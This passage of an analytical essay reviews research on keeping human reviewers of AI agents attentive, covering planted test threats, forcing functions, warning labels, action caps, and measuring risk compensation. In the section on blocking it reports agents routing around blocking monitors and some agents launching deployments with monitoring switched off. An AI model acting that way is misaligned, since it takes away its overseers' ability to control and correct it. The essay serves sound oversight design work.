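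The AI Act has a similar opening. Systems used in high-risk fields are exempt from the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk and have a limited role. One such role is flagging departures from a person's earlier decisions, as long as the system doesn't replace that person's judgement without proper human review. Providers must document why a system qualifies, and systems that profile people never do. Even so, a company has a financial reason to add a reviewer if that costs less than meeting the full requirements, whether or not the reviewer catches anything.

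## Tests of ways to keep people careful

Reviewers whom companies add to satisfy a rule, and users who read permission prompts, protect people only if they pay attention. Psychologists have tested several ways to keep people attentive, mostly outside AI. The best-tested method is to plant fake dangers, which helps people catch more of the real ones, at least for a while. Studies of AI advice have often measured how cautious people feel, which can mislead because overreliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues define it, is an action rather than an attitude.

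### Planting fake dangers

Many countries require airports to use software that projects pictures of guns or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. A company could similarly plant inert copies of dangerous commands among an AI agent's requests to measure what share its reviewers catch. Seeing such commands more often might also make reviewers look harder for them.

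Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the second benefit on students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. Each student did one block of ordinary trials and one with extra planted targets. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them. In another, 81 students found 68.7% without planted targets and 74.4% with them.

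Some students had to look for both a T and an O, but the planted targets were all the same letter, and the students got better at finding only that letter. In a similar experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, and did not inspect more of the display. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted deletions might therefore notice real deletions sooner but still miss a data leak.

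The students also saw planted targets far more often than a working reviewer could. In these two-letter experiments, planting targets doubled the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 actions, a deployer would have to plant about one fake dangerous action for every nine real actions to raise the share to 10%.

People who expect more danger may also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of reading simulated scans that took the same amount of work. Either two people read each image, or one person did and used the time saved for planted cases with feedback. With planted cases, people probably caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with targets from those without. In the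 first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, they compared planted cases with double reading, so planted cases could still help a lone reviewer.

Planted cases can make a reviewer raise too many false alarms. The ideal reviewer described earlier catches 49% of dangers when one action in 10,000 is dangerous. If planted cases lead this reviewer to act as if one action in 100 were dangerous, the catch rate rises to 93%, but the reviewer stops about 1,500 more safe actions for each extra danger caught. If a missed danger is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the added false alarms do more harm than the extra catches prevent. Planted cases make more sense for reviewers who have stopped looking.

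It is unclear how long the benefit of planting cases lasts, so a deployer should assume that it has to keep planting them. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a study in which airport screeners' improvement carried over when threats became rare again, but the screeners searched only one more set of images.

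Planted test images also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the test images planted at a European airport, and 34% looked wrong. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners can learn to spot such oddities instead of weapons. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted images, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap is a reason not to treat a score on planted images as the catch rate for real threats.

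Realistic tests also need checking. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), describes covert tests in which people try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015 the agency in charge concluded that earlier pass rates in one programme were probably too high. The agency still considers planted images an effective way to keep screeners vigilant.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI developers plant flaws in their own agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff. They know of no such test on the people who review the monitors' alerts. At Anthropic, these reviewers read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week, so whether they caught a planted flaw would depend mainly on whether it was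 in a transcript they read.

### Failure training and attention monitors

Another approach is to let people see an automated system fail before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This training seems to have changed behaviour more than the lessons about automation bias in Skitka's research, which did not reduce missed events.

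In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, any extra care participants took after a failed check seemed to fade after one more task, though the numbers were small. Failure training may therefore need repeating.

Cars with partial automation monitor attention continuously. In a month-long study by the American insurance institute IIHS, 14 people driving Teslas responded to attention reminders in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. They let far fewer reminders escalate after the first week. The reminders changed how the drivers handled the steering wheel, but a driver can nudge it while thinking about something else.

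Eye tracking does not fully solve the problem of people missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but these people did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

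Asking people to pick the item in every display that most resembled the target worked better, and they no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But when experimenters also asked whether that item really was a target, people again missed more of the rare ones. Reviewers could similarly name the riskiest action in each batch, but they would still have to decide whether it was really dangerous.

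Boredom may be part of why people become less careful. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked sharing cases with each other. They still doubted that their corrections mattered, understandably, since the staff updated the assistant from their feedback only once. The study describes how the tutors experienced the work, so it is not evidence that they caught more errors.

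### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people at the moment of decision so that they think for themselves. The user might have to record an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. The idea came from medicine, and an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) established it in AI. The experiment gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing than when the AI simply explained its advice. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

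This is a real change in behaviour, but users dislike the interruptions and can often switch to a product without them. Pauses also take time. Suppose each forced pause takes 20 seconds of a programmer's time, worth about $0.33. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and each would cost $100, the pause is worthwhile only if it raises the share of dangerous actions the programmer catches by more than 33 percentage points. If a filter has already removed 80% of the dangerous actions, even catching all the rest wouldn't justify the pause. But if each mistake would cost $10,000, an improvement of two percentage points would justify it even with the filter.

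Pauses therefore belong at the few decisions where people are likely to be wrong and mistakes would be serious. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) criticizes existing designs for assuming that users know when they lack expertise. Its system gives the model a profile of the user's expertise and adds cautions on questions outside it. For a computing specialist, the system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. For a literature specialist, it intervened on all of the same 30 computing questions.

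So far, models can aim the interruptions, which should make them less annoying. But no people took part in this test, so it doesn't show how much time users would lose, how satisfied they would be or whether they would make better decisions.

### A field study of warnings

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETY NUDGES*, tested a gentler approach on 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each exchange to a second AI model, which looked for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, the results were recorded but not shown to users. In the second week, a small label under each answer showed how many problems the model had detected, or that it had detected none.

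Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, but their trust in chatbots barely changed.

The records of what users did are less encouraging. Users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when they couldn't see the warning and 10.8% when they could. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. When the warning was visible, users challenged the chatbot more often (6.2% of the time, compared with 2.4%) but asked for sources less often. They may also have checked facts in other windows, which the extension couldn't record.

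Users reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. Several described the tool as a safety net, so some may have checked less because they felt protected, a form of risk compensation. A change in their tasks could also explain the drop, and the study can't rule this out because everyone saw the warnings in the same week and there was no comparison group. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they verified answers more than before it began. This could be a lasting benefit, but the evidence relies on participants' memory, and being paid to rate the warnings probably made them more attentive than ordinary users would be.

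One user wrote that the label for a clean result "makes me trust the information more", although it meant only that the second model had found no problem. On a test set of 100 conversations, that model agreed with the researchers in 75% of cases about whether there was a problem.

### Limits that do not depend on attention

If people delegate more work to AI than anyone has time to check, even a perfectly attentive reviewer cannot prevent the extra harm. Skilled checkers also miss errors when the workload is ordinary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal case in which neither the lawyer who filed a document nor the trial court noticed that it cited non-existent decisions, and the court relied on those citations in its order.

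The simplest limit is a cap on how much people may delegate. In the invented example at the start, a cap at twice the original delegation would have kept the filter from backfiring. But a cap on the number of actions does not stop users from choosing more dangerous ones. A cap on total spending or deleted records comes closer to limiting harm, if it adds split payments together. Caps also stop useful work, and there seems to be no published measurement of how they affect harm from AI agents.

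The evidence is better for blocking actions outright, because auto mode stopped most of the commands planted in Anthropic's experiment. In Yan's experiment, however, people mostly wrote rules that left the decision to them, and those rules still depend on people paying attention.

Agents can also look for a way around a block. Pistillo and colleagues note that most blocking monitors stop individual actions, so the agent can quickly try another route, and that some of OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Companies therefore need to enforce the most important limits where the agent can't change them, for instance by never giving it the password to the live database.

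The third option is to save human review for actions that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer with an hour to check 1,000 actions could spend seven and a half minutes on each of the eight irreversible ones instead of 3.6 seconds on every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving attention in this way, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI developers publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, such as starting a large training run. Neither proposal comes with outcome data. Saving review for irreversible actions would also depend on recognising them beforehand, which is hard when the command is hidden inside a script.

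### Should users know about a safeguard?

Evans observed that drivers had not measurably responded to safety changes they couldn't notice, which suggests that hiding AI safeguards might keep users as careful as before. The comments on clean results in the Safety Nudges study also support this, since a visible check reassured people more than it should have.

Hiding a filter has drawbacks, though. Users who don't know about it waste time on checks that no longer matter. They may still relax as accidents become rarer, with no figure to check their impression against. And they can't judge whether the agent is safe enough for a job if the company withholds what it knows.

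A third option is to tell users the filter's measured miss rate. Suppose an agent makes 90 routine changes and 10 changes to a live database. Each change has a 1% chance of a fault. A fault costs $1,000 in a routine change and $10,000 in a database change. A review costs $2 and catches half of all faults, and the filter misses 20% of faults. The table assumes that users review a change only when they expect the review to save more than it costs.

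| What users believe | What they review | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no filter | Everything | $200 | $190 | $390 |
| The filter misses 1% | Nothing | $0 | $380 | $380 |
| The filter misses 20% | Database changes | $20 | $280 | $300 |

Hiding the filter leads to the least harm, because users keep making checks, even ones that take more effort than they are worth. Vague reassurance leads to the most harm. Giving users the filter's true miss rate leads to the lowest total of harm and checking effort. A deployer could get most of the benefit of both hiding and disclosure by publishing the miss rate and requiring review where a mistake would hurt outsiders.

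Publishing a safeguard's miss rate will keep people careful only if they respond sensibly to it, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether they do for an AI safeguard. The rate must also come from realistic cases, unlike auto mode's 7% on synthetic attacks, or users will still expect too much. Publishing an overall rate gives attackers little help, but the examples that got through could help them a lot.

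A company can be open about using planted tests. Chen and Howe told their participants that there would be many planted cases, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and people's decisions still changed. A company can announce that it plants fake commands without saying which ones they are.

### How a deployer could measure the offset

A deployer can find out whether a new layer is changing behaviour by recording, before and after adding it, how many actions people delegate, how dangerous those actions are, what share of dangers the reviewers catch, and how much harm results.

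A test should begin at least a month before the new filter starts blocking actions. During that time the filter should run silently and record what it would have blocked, as the Safety Nudges extension did in its first week. Someone should then grade a random sample of actions for danger, including blocked ones, without knowing which period they came from. This gives an estimate of how much the filter would help if nobody changed their behaviour.

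Next, the deployer should switch the filter on for randomly chosen teams and leave the others until later. Delegation to AI agents has been growing anyway, and the teams still without it show by how much. The table gives invented monthly figures for one group of teams.

| | Before | Expected later, no filter | Expected later, with filter | Observed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions delegated | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
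| Dangerous share | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Filter's miss rate | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewers' miss rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Harms | 50 | 60 | 12 | 25 |

The filter should have prevented 48 harms but prevented about 35, so the offset is about 28%. Without the waiting teams for comparison, the deployer would have attributed all the growth in delegation to the filter and calculated an offset of 38%.

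A deployer can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous cases by planting some among the cases they review, both before and after the filter is added. The planted cases should be of kinds that the filter lets through, and equally difficult in both periods. Otherwise reviewers will seem to get worse simply because the filter now removes the easy cases. The deployer would need about 95 planted cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%, and more if a few reviewers handle most of them.

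Serious harm is usually too rare to measure reliably in a few months, so the deployer should also record near misses and how long staff take to stop a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so counting the alert as a problem stopped would have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

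Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear losing their jobs may learn to recognise the planted cases or reject anything doubtful, which would make the catch rate look better than it is. Reporting results by team, and responding to a bad month with breaks or a lighter workload, would give them less reason to do so.
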